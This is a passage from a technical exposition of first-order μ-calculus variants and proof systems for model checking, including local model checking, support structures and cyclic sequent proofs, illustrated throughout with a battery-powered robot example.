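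Arguments can also store data that a later step needs. Gurov considers a memory cell:

Mem(x) = out(x).Mem(x) + in(y).Mem(y)

The plus sign is a choice, so the cell can either output its value or receive a new one. The property that it always outputs the value last written is beyond the propositional μ-calculus. With an argument x for the last value written, it becomes

νZ.λx.(∀y.[out(y)](y = x ∧ Z(x)) ∧ ∀y.[in(y)]Z(y))

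Any output y must equal x, and any input y replaces x. Mem(0) satisfies this predicate with argument 0.

### Three logics with one name

In this logic, a condition b is true in every state or in none, so a formula can refer to the robot's actions but not to its battery level. Other researchers use the same name for different logics, and "never stranded" is written differently in each.

**The process version**, by Gurov, Berezin and Kapron, keeps the modalities and applies them to a separately described process. The stranded states are the only ones without transitions, so "never stranded" means that some action is always possible:

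νZ.((⟨out⟩true ∨ ⟨home⟩true ∨ ∃n.⟨charge(n)⟩true) ∧ [out]Z ∧ [home]Z ∧ ∀n.[charge(n)]Z)

The formula contains no description of how the robot works. One checks it against the robot's transition system at (0, 0).

**The relational version** is Dam's. It is plain first-order logic, with "and", "or", "not", equality and quantifiers, plus predicates that fixpoints define. Even the natural numbers can be such a predicate:

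nat = μX(n).(n = 0 ∨ ∃m.(n = m + 1 ∧ X(m)))

The transition relation is another. For the robot, let Step(d, b, d′, b′) hold if one of these three conditions does:

- b ≥ d + 2 ∧ d′ = d + 1 ∧ b′ = b − 1
- d ≥ 1 ∧ b ≥ 1 ∧ d′ = d − 1 ∧ b′ = b − 1
- d = 0 ∧ d′ = 0 ∧ b′ ≥ 1

"Never stranded" is then

(νX(d, b).((d = 0 ∨ b ≥ 1) ∧ ∀d′, b′.(Step(d, b, d′, b′) → X(d′, b′))))(0, 0)

Box and diamond remain as abbreviations. "[a]F holds at p" is short for "F(q) holds for every q with TransRel(p, a, q)", where TransRel is the transition relation. "⟨a⟩F holds at p" is short for the same statement with "some q" in place of "every q".

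Unlike the robot's Step, the transition relation of a programming language usually needs a fixpoint. In CCS, for example, p₁ + p₂ can do whatever p₁ or p₂ can do, so the definition of TransRel refers to itself. Dam defines TransRel with μ, so it contains only transitions that follow from the language's rules in finitely many steps. The same logic can then describe the data, the programming language and the property, and a user can switch to another language by changing a definition.

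**The assignment version** comes from Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2025), in *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games*. A state gives a value to every variable, and modalities change those values. The formula ⟨x := θ⟩φ holds if φ holds once x has taken the value of the expression θ. There is also an action x := *, which gives x an arbitrary value. So ∃x φ is the same as ⟨x := *⟩φ, and ∀x φ the same as [x := *]φ, which makes a quantifier a kind of transition. "Never stranded" holds in the state with d = 0 and b = 0 if the following formula does:

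νX.((d = 0 ∨ b ≥ 1) ∧ (b ≥ d + 2 → [d := d + 1][b := b − 1]X) ∧ (d ≥ 1 ∧ b ≥ 1 → [d := d − 1][b := b − 1]X) ∧ (d = 0 → [b := *](b ≥ 1 → X)))

| | Process version | Relational version | Assignment version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the robot | separate from the formula | a defined relation | assignments in the formula |
| What a state is | a point in a transition system | an ordinary value or list of values | a value for every variable |
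| What X or Z stands for | a function from data to sets of states | a relation on values | a set of states |
| How a formula gets at the battery level | only through actions | directly | directly |

In the assignment version, X has no arguments, but whether it holds can depend on every variable, so some laws of ordinary first-order logic change. For example, ∃d X may not imply X, even though d does not occur in X. If X is the set of states with d = 0, then ∃d X holds in every state, but X does not. Replacing d by d + 1 in X gives ⟨d := d + 1⟩X, because X can depend on d even though d does not occur in it.

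*First-Order Game Logic and Modal μ-Calculus* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2022) allowed abstract actions as well as assignments, and an abstract action could be any relation between states. In the 2025 version, each abstract action has a list of the variables it may change, so facts about only the other variables stay true after it. An abstract action can also stand for a move in a game, and Abou El Wafa and Platzer prove that the logic is equivalent to a first-order logic of games.

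### Carrying a value across a transition

Suppose now that we want to state that, whenever the robot is away from the dock, its next move drains the battery. This compares the levels before and after a transition. Let b and d be the robot's current values, which transitions change, and let v be a data variable, which they leave alone. The formula is

νX.((∀v. (b = v ∧ d ≥ 1) → [−](b ≤ v−1)) ∧ [−]X)

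In state (1, 3), only v = 3 satisfies b = v. The robot can go out to (2, 2) or home to (0, 2), and in both states b ≤ 2. The part [−]X requires the same test in every later state, each time with a new v.

Calvanese, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018), in *First-order μ-calculus over generic transition systems and applications to the situation calculus*, call this "quantification across" states. Without it, one would have to write a separate condition for each number:

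- (b = 1 ∧ d ≥ 1) → [−](b ≤ 0)
- (b = 2 ∧ d ≥ 1) → [−](b ≤ 1)
- (b = 3 ∧ d ≥ 1) → [−](b ≤ 2)

These three are enough for the capped robot. Without the cap there are infinitely many, and no finite formula can list them. Calvanese and colleagues observe that a temporal logic whose quantifiers apply only within a single state is still quite similar to a propositional one.

The place of the quantifier matters. Inside the box, as in [−]∀v.(b = v → b ≤ v − 1), it compares the new level with itself, and the formula fails whenever a transition is possible. Outside the fixpoint, it fixes v once and for all:

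∀v.(b = v → νX.((d ≥ 1 → [−](b ≤ v − 1)) ∧ [−]X))

This compares every later level with the starting level. It is false at (0, 0) because the robot can charge to 4, go out to (1, 3) and continue to (2, 2), where the level is still above its starting value of 0.

The original formula is a safety property, since a single move that starts at d ≥ 1 and does not drain the battery would refute it. It also states that b falls with every move until the robot is back at the dock, which the earlier liveness argument depends on.

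The relational version needs no extra variable for this, because the old values stay in scope next to the new ones. There the test is ∀d′, b′.((d ≥ 1 ∧ Step(d, b, d′, b′)) → b′ ≤ b − 1). In the assignment version b := b − 1 overwrites the old level, so one has to save a copy first. For the move home this gives

(d ≥ 1 ∧ b ≥ 1) → [v := b][d := d − 1][b := b − 1](b ≤ v − 1)

The process version has no access to b. The nearest property it can express is that, after charge(n), the robot makes at most n moves before the next charge:

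νZ.λm.(∀n.[charge(n)]Z(n) ∧ [out](m ≥ 1 ∧ Z(m − 1)) ∧ [home](m ≥ 1 ∧ Z(m − 1)))

The argument m starts at 0, becomes n after charge(n), and falls by one with each move, so it tracks the battery level using only the system's actions.

### Restricting which values a formula can carry

Researchers in databases and planning have studied quantification across states for systems whose states are databases. The supply of possible objects is infinite, but a given state usually mentions only a few of them. The objects that it mentions form its active domain, and live(x) means that x is one of them. Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*, defined two logics that restrict quantifiers to live objects. Calvanese and colleagues later compared them with the unrestricted logic, μL:

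| Logic | Quantifier | Modalities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| μL | ∃x.Φ | ⟨−⟩Φ and [−]Φ |
| μLa | ∃x.(live(x) ∧ Φ) | ⟨−⟩Φ and [−]Φ |
| μLp | ∃x.(live(x) ∧ Φ) | live(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩Φ and live(x) ∧ [−]Φ |

In the last row, x in the modalities stands for all the free data variables of Φ. Fixpoint variables take no arguments in any of these logics. A formula can therefore carry a value round a loop unchanged but, unlike the memory-cell formula, it has no argument in which to update that value.

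In μL, a quantifier can pick out objects that have not appeared yet:

∃x, y.(x ≠ y ∧ μZ.(Student(x) ∨ ⟨−⟩Z) ∧ μZ.(Student(y) ∨ ⟨−⟩Z))

This means that two different people can each become a student, possibly in different futures. Neither has to be in the database now. μLa does not allow such a choice, since its quantifiers range only over objects in the current state. Once a formula has picked an object, though, it can still refer to that object after it has left the database. An example is "each current student can eventually graduate":

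∀x.(Student(x) → μY.(∃y.Graduates(x, y) ∨ ⟨−⟩Y))

Here y is the final mark. Calvanese and colleagues point out that this formula already belongs to μLa in effect, because every current student is live and so is every mark in a graduation record. The μLp version adds the condition that x stays in the database until then:

∀x.(Student(x) → μY.(∃y.Graduates(x, y) ∨ (live(x) ∧ ⟨−⟩Y)))

Suppose a student can graduate only by dropping out, having the record deleted, and enrolling again later. The μLa formula holds for this student, but the μLp formula does not. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues also give a variant that replaces "x is live and" with "if x is live", which counts a deleted record as success. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how it should treat a deletion.

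The 2018 definition tests whether x is live before the transition, as in the table, while the 2012 definition tests this afterwards, as in ⟨−⟩(live(x) ∧ Φ). The difference can matter, as the battery formula shows. Suppose the robot's state contains only the numbers d and b, and comparisons between numbers are built in. The old level v is live before a move, so the 2018 version of μLp can express the comparison with the new level. After a move from any reachable state away from the dock, v is no longer in the state. With the 2012 check, [−](live(v) ∧ b ≤ v − 1) is then false even though the battery drains correctly. The alternative, [−](live(v) → b ≤ v − 1), is true, but it would also be true if each move raised the level, because v would again be gone.

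*Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) uses the same kind of restriction in the situation calculus, a first-order language for describing actions and their effects. These restrictions are meant to make verification decidable for some systems with infinitely many states.

For a large class of systems, the three logics distinguish the same states. Calvanese and colleagues proved that if some μL formula distinguishes two states, so does some μLp formula. The theorem requires every state to have a finite active domain and the system to be generic, which means that renaming the objects in a state only renames them in its successors. A system that uses customer numbers only as names can be generic, but the robot is not, because it calculates with its numbers. For example, it has a transition from (1, 3) to (2, 2). Swapping 2 and 3 turns this into a transition from (1, 2) to (3, 3),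 which the robot does not have.

Quantification across states also changes how the μ-calculus compares with LTL. The propositional μ-calculus can express every LTL property, but Calvanese and colleagues proved that μL cannot express every first-order LTL property, contrary to what researchers had commonly assumed. They proved this indirectly, from the fact that for certain systems verification is decidable for μL but not for first-order LTL.

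### Comparison with least fixpoint logic

First-order least fixpoint logic, or LFP, extends first-order logic with an operator that defines a relation as a least fixpoint. Yiannis Moschovakis studied it systematically in 1974, and Alfred Aho and Jeffrey Ullman proposed it as a database query language in 1979. A typical use is to define "there is a path from x to y" from "there is an edge from x to y", which first-order logic alone cannot do. Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi showed independently that, on finite structures with an order, LFP defines exactly the properties decidable in polynomial time.

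The relational version of the μ-calculus is essentially LFP, with numbered approximants added for use in proofs. Abou El Wafa and Platzer show that the assignment version has the same expressive power as LFP if x := * is the only basic action. The main difference is that an LFP fixpoint defines a relation with a fixed number of arguments, while a fixpoint in the assignment version is a condition on all variables at once. But a formula mentions only finitely many variables, so if they are d and b, one can replace X by a relation X(d, b). In the other direction, a use of X(d + 1, b − 1) becomes [d := d + 1][b := b − 1]X.

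The assignments need no separate symbol, because quantifiers can define them. If y is a variable that occurs nowhere else, ⟨x := θ⟩φ is equivalent to

∃y.(y = θ ∧ ∃x.(x = y ∧ φ))

The variable y holds the new value while x changes. It is needed because θ may contain x. Without y, the assignment d := d + 1 would be written as ∃d.(d = d + 1 ∧ φ), which is false for every φ.

We can also translate the process version into LFP by treating states as objects alongside the data. Let T(s, v, t) mean that there is an out(v)-transition from s to t. Then [out(e)]Φ at state s becomes "for all t, if T(s, e, t) then Φ holds at t". A fixpoint with n data arguments becomes a relation with n + 1 arguments, where the extra argument is the state.

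Not every LFP formula can be translated back, because LFP formulas can compare two states and modal formulas cannot. For example, LFP can express "there are two different start-transitions". This is true of a machine with two start-transitions to separate but identical copies of a state, and false of a machine with one start-transition to a single copy. Every modal formula has the same truth value for both machines because they are bisimilar, meaning that each can match any transition of the other indefinitely. Calvanese and colleagues state the corresponding result for μL, that bisimilar systems satisfy the same formulas. This is usually welcome in specifications, because a robot's safety should not depend on how many copies of a state its description contains.

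## Rules for proving that a state satisfies a formula

Computing a fixpoint stage by stage finds every state where a formula holds, but often we only need to know about one state, such as the robot's start. With a battery cap of 3, the robot can reach only six of its 16 states from (0, 0), namely (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 1) and (1, 2), so a proof that it is never stranded need not mention the other ten. *Local Model Checking in the Modal Mu-Calculus*, by Stirling and Walker, gives a method for finite systems based on this observation. Their "local" model checker starts with one state and one formula and searches for a proof that the state satisfies the formula, exploring only the transitions relevant to that formula.

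### From goals to subgoals

The proofs consist of judgements B ⊢ s : φ, which mean that state s satisfies φ whenever the data satisfy condition B. Since s may contain variables, one judgement can cover infinitely many states. For example, b ≥ d ⊢ (d, b) : φ is about every state with enough charge to get home. Gurov and colleagues use judgements of this kind, with a process in the place of s. Each rule replaces a goal by subgoals that together imply it:

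| Formula in the goal | What to prove instead |
| --- | --- |
| a condition on data | nothing, if B implies it |
| φ ∧ ψ | both φ and ψ |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ, whichever the prover chooses |
| ∀x.φ | φ with a new variable y in place of x |
| ∃x.φ | φ with an expression of the prover's choice in place of x |
| [a]φ | φ after each a-transition, assuming that the transition is possible |
| ⟨a⟩φ | φ after one a-transition, which B must guarantee to be possible |
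| μX.φ or νX.φ | its unfolding |

The rules for box and diamond use the condition on a transition differently. To prove [out]φ at (d, b), one adds b ≥ d + 2 to the assumptions B, because there is nothing to prove if the robot cannot go out, and then proves φ at (d + 1, b − 1). To prove ⟨out⟩φ, one must show that b ≥ d + 2 already follows from B.

Some rules apply to any formula. If B is contradictory, the goal is proved. If B implies "B₁ or B₂", it is enough to prove the goal under each of B₁ and B₂. Suppose we want to show that a robot with b ≥ 1 can always perform "home" or charge(1). Neither half of ⟨home⟩true ∨ ⟨charge(1)⟩true holds for every d, so the prover cannot choose one at the start. It can first split on d, then choose charge(1) when d = 0 and "home" when d ≥ 1.

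### Tags that record visited states

These rules are enough for formulas without fixpoints, since every subgoal is shorter than its goal. But unfolding a fixpoint makes the formula longer, so the same goal can come up again. For example, the robot can perform charge(1) at (0, 1) and stay there, so proving "never stranded from (0, 1)" requires proving the same goal again. A prover that keeps unfolding therefore never finishes.

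The remedy is to record which states the proof has already visited for this fixpoint. Glynn Winskel wrote the record into the fixpoint formula itself, as a tag. Schuppe and Gurov (2023), in *Soundness and Completeness of a Model-Checking Proof System for CTL*, attach it to the whole judgement, which is simpler and works because CTL's fixpoints do not depend on one another. They wrote their system for a logic course at KTH in Stockholm, where students can implement it in Prolog and check models of up to a few thousand states. It leaves out CTL's "until" operator, as an exercise. The rules for the fixpoint operators at a state s are:

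| Formula | If s is in the tag | If s is not in the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG φ (always φ) | proved | prove φ at s, and AG φ at every successor |
| EG φ (always φ on some path) | proved | prove φ at s, and EG φ at one successor |
| AF φ (φ is inevitable) | no rule applies | prove φ at s, or AF φ at every successor |
| EF φ (φ can be reached) | no rule applies | prove φ at s, or EF φ at one successor |

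Whenever the proof moves on to a successor of s, it adds s to the tag. For "never stranded", one branch goes from (0, 0) by charge(2) to (0, 2), then to (1, 1) and back to (0, 0). This branch closes because (0, 0) is already in the tag. The loop at (0, 1) closes in the same way.

The loop at (0, 1) has the opposite effect on the proof of AF (d ≥ 1), which means "the robot will eventually leave the dock". The robot is still docked when it returns to (0, 1), and no rule applies, so the proof fails. It should fail, because the robot can recharge forever. Closing the branch would be circular, since it would assume that the robot eventually leaves in order to prove it.

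A lemma about fixpoints justifies both treatments. Let F be the operator of the fixpoint, and let V be the greatest fixpoint of the operator that maps Y to F(Y) ∪ {s}, which counts s as already proved. Then s is in νX.F(X) exactly when s is in F(V):

- Suppose s is in νX.F(X). Adding s to the operator's output can only enlarge its greatest fixpoint, so νX.F(X) ⊆ V. Applying F to both sides gives νX.F(X) ⊆ F(V), so s is in F(V).
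- Suppose s is in F(V). Then V = F(V) ∪ {s} = F(V), so V is itself a fixpoint of F. It therefore lies inside the greatest one, and it contains s.

A state s is in the least fixpoint μX.F(X) exactly when it is in F(W), where W is the least fixpoint of the operator that maps Y to F(Y) with s removed. This holds because a state enters a least fixpoint only through states that entered at earlier stages, and s cannot enter before itself. A proof that s is in the fixpoint therefore never needs to assume that s is in it, and disallowing that assumption makes no true claim unprovable.

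Every rule in Schuppe and Gurov's system either shortens the formula or adds a state to the tag, so the search always ends on a finite system. If a judgement is true, some rule reduces it to subgoals that are all true. The search therefore finds a proof of every true judgement.

Their definition of a system allows dead ends, so the rule for AF has the same flaw as the μ-calculus formula for inevitability when that formula omits ⟨−⟩true. The rule lets us prove that a stranded robot is certain to dock. If each stranded state has a transition to itself, the proof fails because it returns to (1, 0) when (1, 0) is already in the tag.

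When fixpoints do depend on one another, the record has to show which fixpoint the proof returned to. Stirling and Walker replace each fixpoint formula by a constant, a name that stands for it, before unfolding. Take "some path meets p infinitely often", νX.μY.((p ∧ ⟨−⟩X) ∨ ⟨−⟩Y), on the machine that can wait, go to work, and go back to waiting, with p true only at work. Let U name the whole formula and V the inner fixpoint. The proof runs as follows:

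1. The goal is "wait : U", which unfolds to "wait : V".
2. The prover chooses ⟨−⟩V and moves to "work : V".
3. Here p holds, so the prover chooses p ∧ ⟨−⟩U and moves back to "wait : U".

The proof has now returned to a greatest fixpoint, so it is complete. If the prover had chosen to keep waiting in step 2, it would have returned to "wait : V", a least fixpoint, and failed. Each time U unfolds, the inner fixpoint gets a new name, so earlier visits to the inner fixpoint don't count as repeats.

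### Proofs about sets of states

Without the battery cap, these trees no longer work for the robot, because the start state alone has infinitely many successors, one for every charge(n). Computing the stages of the safety formula does not finish either, because the stages reach b ≥ d only at stage ω. A person or a program therefore has to supply the condition b ≥ d.

*Local model checking for infinite state spaces* (Bradfield and Stirling, 1992) gives a proof system whose judgements have the form S ⊢ φ, meaning that every state in S, a possibly infinite set, satisfies φ. For φ ∨ ψ, the prover splits S into a part for φ and a part for ψ. For [a]φ, the new set contains all a-successors of states in S, and for ⟨a⟩φ it contains one chosen a-successor for each state. The prover may also replace S with a larger set. A branch stops when it returns to the same constant with a set contained in the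 earlier one.

Let I be the set of states with b ≥ d, and let U name the safety formula νX.(¬stranded ∧ [−]X). The whole proof for the uncapped robot is:

| Line | Judgement | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {(0, 0)} ⊢ νX.(¬stranded ∧ [−]X) | the goal |
| 2 | I ⊢ νX.(¬stranded ∧ [−]X) | enlarge the set |
| 3 | I ⊢ U | name the formula |
| 4 | I ⊢ ¬stranded ∧ [−]U | unfold |
| 5 | I ⊢ ¬stranded | left half of line 4, true because b ≥ d |
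| 6 | I ⊢ [−]U | right half of line 4 |
| 7 | successors of I ⊢ U | contained in I, so a return to line 3 |

The return is to a greatest fixpoint, so it succeeds. The arithmetic is the same as in the five sequents that showed that b ≥ d is an invariant. The start condition justifies line 2, the three conditions on transitions justify line 7, and the last sequent justifies line 5. Every step except line 2 is mechanical.

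### Why a least fixpoint needs a ranking function

"The robot will eventually be docked" is written μX.(docked ∨ (⟨−⟩true ∧ [−]X)). To prove that every state in I satisfies this formula, let V name it, D be the docked states in I, and A be the states in I that are away from the dock.

| Line | Judgement | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I ⊢ V | the goal, with the formula named |
| 2 | I ⊢ docked ∨ (⟨−⟩true ∧ [−]V) | unfold |
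| 3 | D ⊢ docked | true |
| 4 | A ⊢ ⟨−⟩true ∧ [−]V | the rest of I |
| 5 | A ⊢ ⟨−⟩true | b ≥ d ≥ 1, so "home" is possible |
| 6 | A ⊢ [−]V | right half of line 4 |
| 7 | successors of A ⊢ V | contained in I, so a return to line 1 |

This time the loop returns to a least fixpoint, so the proof needs one more check. State t is below state s if the proof's loop leads from s in line 1 to t in line 7. The loop succeeds only if this order is well-founded, which means that no sequence of states descends forever. Here t is below s when s is away from the dock and has a transition to t. Every such transition lowers the battery level b, the ranking function, by one, so the order is well-founded and the proof is complete. The distance d would not work as a ranking function because "out" increases it.

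The proof needs the order as well as the invariant I. Without the order, we could seem to prove that from every state in I the robot eventually leaves the dock, which is false. The earlier argument would still go through with "away" in place of "docked" and A and D swapped, since every docked state has a transition and all its successors are in I. Only the order rules this proof out, because charge(1) would put (0, 1) below itself. The invariant alone proves only the same formula with ν in place of μ, which says that the robot either leaves the dock or can carry on for ever.

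A ranking function without an invariant isn't enough either. Starting from (2, 1), every move also lowers the battery level, but the robot ends up stranded at (1, 0). Line 5 of the proof uses b ≥ d to exclude this case.

The prover's choices also affect the order. In line 4, the prover may put the docked states into the right half as well, since they have transitions too. The loop at (0, 1) would then make the order fail, although the claim is true.

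### Support structures and timed properties

*Extensible Proof Systems for Infinite-State Systems* (Cleaveland and Keiren, 2023) expresses this asymmetry in a single definition. Let F be a monotone operator, S a set of states and ≺ a relation on S. The pair (S, ≺) is a support structure for F if every s in S belongs to F({t ∈ S : t ≺ s}). In other words, the states below s are enough to justify s.

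- S lies inside the greatest fixpoint if it has a support structure of any kind. We may let every state be below every other and below itself, and the definition then reduces to S ⊆ F(S), the usual condition for an invariant.
- S lies inside the least fixpoint if it has a support structure whose relation is well-founded.

For the least-fixpoint case, we need to show that S lies inside every set Y with F(Y) ⊆ Y, because the least fixpoint is the intersection of all such sets. Let s be any state in S, and suppose that all states below s are already in Y. Then s is in F of the set of those states, so it is in F(Y) and therefore in Y. Because the order is well-founded, it follows by induction that every state in S is in Y.

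Conversely, ordering the states of any least fixpoint by the stage at which they enter it gives a well-founded support structure. So whenever a claim of this kind is true, a ranking exists, though its values may have to be ordinals, as with the claim that every run of the countdown process stops.

With nested fixpoints, the order must account for inner loops. For example, μX.νY.((p ∨ [−]X) ∧ [−]Y) means that on every path, p eventually holds forever. A proof can repeat the inner loop for Y any number of times before it reaches a state where p is false and returns to X. The order for X therefore puts t below s if a proof can get from s to t in this way. This order is well-founded exactly when p is false only finitely often on every path in the set.

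Bradfield and Stirling proved their system sound differently, using infinitely long formulas and fixpoints unfolded a given ordinal number of times. According to Cleaveland and Keiren, that argument was so intricate that any change to the rules essentially meant proving soundness and completeness again, which limited the system's practical use. They instead show that the orders in a successful proof are support structures, and soundness follows from the facts about fixpoints above. Adding an operator then requires only a few new cases in the proof. The main one is checking that the operator's rule is locally correct, meaning that s satisfies the goal if the states it directly depends on satisfy the subgoals.

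They demonstrate this with real time. A timed transition system has ordinary actions and also transitions labelled with a delay, which can be any non-negative real number. The diamond operator can say that ψ holds after some delay, but nothing about the time in between. Two new operators can:

- **Until:** after some possible delay ψ holds, and φ holds at every earlier moment. An example is that a battery can stay cool until it is full.
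- **Release:** ψ holds after every possible delay, unless φ held at some earlier moment.

To prove an "until" formula for a set S, the prover chooses a delay for each state in S. The two subgoals are to show that φ holds in every state the system passes through before the delay ends, and that ψ holds in the states it reaches when the delay ends. The soundness and completeness proofs still work once cases are added for the two operators.

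Cleaveland and Keiren also consider a cruder test that is easier to automate. A program keeps unfolding a least fixpoint until no states are left, and never has to check an order. To prove that a robot at (2, 5) will dock, it goes through these sets, dropping docked states as they appear:

{(2, 5)}, {(1, 4), (3, 4)}, {(0, 3), (2, 3)}, {(1, 2)}, {(0, 1)}, ∅

This process never ends for the whole of I. The successors of A are all of I, so each round starts with the same set, and the proof can finish only with a ranking function. The test is always sound. It is also complete for some useful systems with infinitely many states, including timed automata (finite machines with clocks), if the formula has no alternation.

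### Induction over data

A program must have a way to write down a set of states such as I. Gurov and colleagues represent the set with the condition B and variables in the process. Their tags record a condition, a process and the fixpoint's arguments. A branch closes when the same three expressions recur, which a program can check just by comparing text.

For a greatest fixpoint, the work lies in finding a goal general enough to repeat. Consider a process R(x, y) that outputs the pair (x + 2, y + 3) and becomes R(x + 1, y + 2). Starting from R(0, 1), it outputs (2, 4), (3, 6), (4, 8) and so on. That it can go on producing pairs (x, 2x) for ever, starting with x = 2, is Θ(2), where

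Θ = νZ.λx.⟨out(x, 2x)⟩Z(x + 1)

Unfolding leads from R(0, 1) : Θ(2) to R(1, 3) : Θ(3) and then R(2, 5) : Θ(4). No goal repeats, but they all have the form R(x, 2x + 1) : Θ(x + 2). If we prove this general goal instead, one unfolding gives R(x + 1, 2x + 3) : Θ(x + 3). This is the general goal with x + 1 in place of x, so the proof closes. The equation y = 2x + 1 plays the same role here as b ≥ d does for the robot.

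For a least fixpoint, the tag has to contain an induction hypothesis. Winskel's tags covered only greatest fixpoints. Henrik Andersen extended them to least fixpoints by induction on sets of processes, but one rule needed infinitely many subgoals. Gurov and colleagues avoid this by induction on the data values. Recall that the countdown process Q(x) outputs x and becomes Q(x − 1) if x > 0, and that Π = μZ.λx.[out(x)]Z(x − 1) rules out the infinite sequence x, x − 1, x − 2, …. The proof of Q(y) : Π(y) for every integer y has four steps:

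1. Replace y by a new constant c, which stands for one fixed but unknown integer.
2. Unfold Π once, and record in the tag the hypothesis that, if c > 0, then Q(c − 1) satisfies Π(c − 1).
3. Follow the output. It is possible only if c > 0, so the remaining goal is c > 0 ⊢ Q(c − 1) : Π(c − 1).
4. Close the branch, since this is the hypothesis in the tag.

The rule's side condition requires the step from c to c − 1 under the condition c > 0 to be well-founded. It is, because no integer can decrease forever while staying positive. If the process counted up instead, the step from c to c + 1 would not be well-founded.

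The tags for R and Q show the difference between ν and μ. The tag for R contains a variable x, so it covers every value, including the one the proof started from. The tag for Q contains the constant c, and the rules don't allow substituting anything for c. This tag therefore covers only c − 1, and the prover cannot use it to assume the claim about c itself.

Gurov and colleagues proved that these rules are sound but left their completeness open. The rules apply to a process with a known definition and no parallel parts. For two processes running in parallel, we would like to prove properties of each separately and combine the results. This requires judgements that let us assume a property of a process without knowing its definition.

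## Sequents, ordinal approximations and cyclic proofs

Sequents can express such judgements, because formulas can stand on both sides of ⊢. To assume that an unknown process x satisfies φ, one writes x : φ on the left. Dam and Gurov (2002), in *μ-Calculus with Explicit Points and Approximations*, built a proof system for the modal μ-calculus from sequents that contain three kinds of claim, each allowed on either side:

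- p : φ means that state p satisfies φ.
- p –a→ q means that p has an a-transition to q.
- κ′ < κ means that the ordinal κ′ is smaller than the ordinal κ.

For example, x : [a]φ, x –a→ y ⊢ y : φ is valid whatever states x and y stand for.

The transition claims come from a 1995 system by Alex Simpson for modal logic without fixpoints. The ordinals handle fixpoints. A tag that records visited states works well when a proof has a single formula to prove, but in a sequent a fixpoint formula can also be an assumption. The cut rule, which proves a lemma and then uses it as an assumption, even puts the same formula on both sides. Dam had earlier controlled this with side conditions on the syntax of formulas, which Dam and Gurov call "unnecessarily restrictive". Their new system instead names the stages of a fixpoint in the formulas.

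Let U be a least fixpoint μX.φ, and let φ(U) be its unfolding. The formula U^κ stands for stage κ of the construction of U. Two facts connect the stages to the fixpoint:

- p satisfies U exactly when p satisfies U^κ for some κ.
- p satisfies U^κ exactly when p satisfies φ(U^κ′) for some κ′ < κ.

The second fact covers zero, successors and limits at once, so the rules need no separate cases for them.

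### The rules for boxes and fixpoints

In this table a variable is fresh if it does not occur in the sequent to be proved.

| Rule | To prove | Prove instead | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [a] on the right | Γ ⊢ p : [a]φ, Δ | Γ, p –a→ x ⊢ x : φ, Δ | x is fresh |
| [a] on the left | Γ, p : [a]φ ⊢ Δ | Γ ⊢ p –a→ q, Δ and Γ, q : φ ⊢ Δ | the prover chooses q |
| μ on the left | Γ, p : U ⊢ Δ | Γ, p : U^κ ⊢ Δ | κ is fresh |
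| μ on the right | Γ ⊢ p : U, Δ | Γ ⊢ p : φ(U), Δ | none |
| μ^κ on the left | Γ, p : U^κ ⊢ Δ | Γ, κ′ < κ, p : φ(U^κ′) ⊢ Δ | κ′ is fresh |
| μ^κ on the right | Γ ⊢ p : U^κ, Δ | Γ ⊢ κ′ < κ, Δ and Γ ⊢ p : φ(U^κ′), Δ | the prover chooses κ′ |

If we assume that p satisfies U, then p is in some stage, but we do not know which, so the rule for μ on the left introduces a new variable κ for that stage. Unfolding U^κ on the left introduces a second new variable, κ′, with the assumption that κ′ < κ. To prove U^κ on the right, we must choose a κ′ ourselves and prove that κ′ < κ. The rule for μ on the right uses no ordinal, because a state that satisfies φ(U) satisfies U.

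The rules for ν are dual to those for μ. A state is in a greatest fixpoint if it is in every stage, so the right rule for ν introduces a fresh κ, and unfolding ν^κ on the right introduces a fresh κ′ < κ. On the left, ν unfolds directly, and unfolding ν^κ requires a κ′ already known to be smaller than κ. Likewise, ⟨a⟩ on the left introduces a fresh successor, and on the right the prover names one.

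*On global induction mechanisms in a µ-calculus with explicit approximations* (Sprenger and Dam, 2003) carries the system over to the first-order μ-calculus and adds quantifiers over ordinals. It also gives an argument, credited to an anonymous referee, that the plain unfolding rule for μ on the right is indispensable. If a least fixpoint formula U meant only its stage ω, and ordinal variables stood only for natural numbers, all the other rules would still be sound. But let U be μZ.[−]Z, which means "every run stops", and let P be the countdown process, which enters U only at stage ω + 1. All of P's successors enter at finite stages, so P would satisfy [−]U but not U. The right-hand rule would then derive a falsehood from a truth, so this rule forces U to be a real fixpoint.

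### A cyclic proof that the robot docks

We can now prove in first-order form that a robot with enough charge will inevitably dock. We reuse the least fixpoint nat, so nat(b) unfolds to "b = 0, or b = m + 1 for some m in nat". Inevitable docking becomes

Dock = μX(d, b).(d = 0 ∨ (∃d′, b′.Step(d, b, d′, b′) ∧ ∀d′, b′.(Step(d, b, d′, b′) → X(d′, b′))))

where Step is the robot's transition relation. We take the ordinary facts of arithmetic as given.

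| Line | Sequent | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | nat(b), b ≥ d ≥ 0 ⊢ Dock(d, b) | the goal |
| 2 | nat^κ(b), b ≥ d ≥ 0 ⊢ Dock(d, b) | μ on the left, with κ fresh |
| 3 | d = 0 ⊢ d = 0 | unfold Dock; the case d = 0 |
| 4 | b ≥ d ≥ 1 ⊢ ∃d′, b′.Step(d, b, d′, b′) | the case d ≥ 1; "home" is possible |
| 5 | nat^κ(b), b ≥ d ≥ 1, Step(d, b, d′, b′) ⊢ Dock(d′, b′) | the case d ≥ 1; any next state |
| 6 | κ′ < κ, nat^κ′(m), b = m + 1, b ≥ d ≥ 1, Step(d, b, d′, b′) ⊢ Dock(d′, b′) | unfold nat^κ on the left; b = 0 contradicts b ≥ 1 |
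| 7 | κ′ < κ, nat^κ′(m), m ≥ d + 1 ≥ 0 ⊢ Dock(d + 1, m) | the step is "out" |
| 8 | κ′ < κ, nat^κ′(m), m ≥ d − 1 ≥ 0 ⊢ Dock(d − 1, m) | the step is "home" |

The robot cannot charge in line 6, because d ≥ 1. Lines 7 and 8 both have the form of line 2, with m in place of b, κ′ in place of κ, and d + 1 or d − 1 in place of d. We draw an arrow from each of them back to line 2 and stop.

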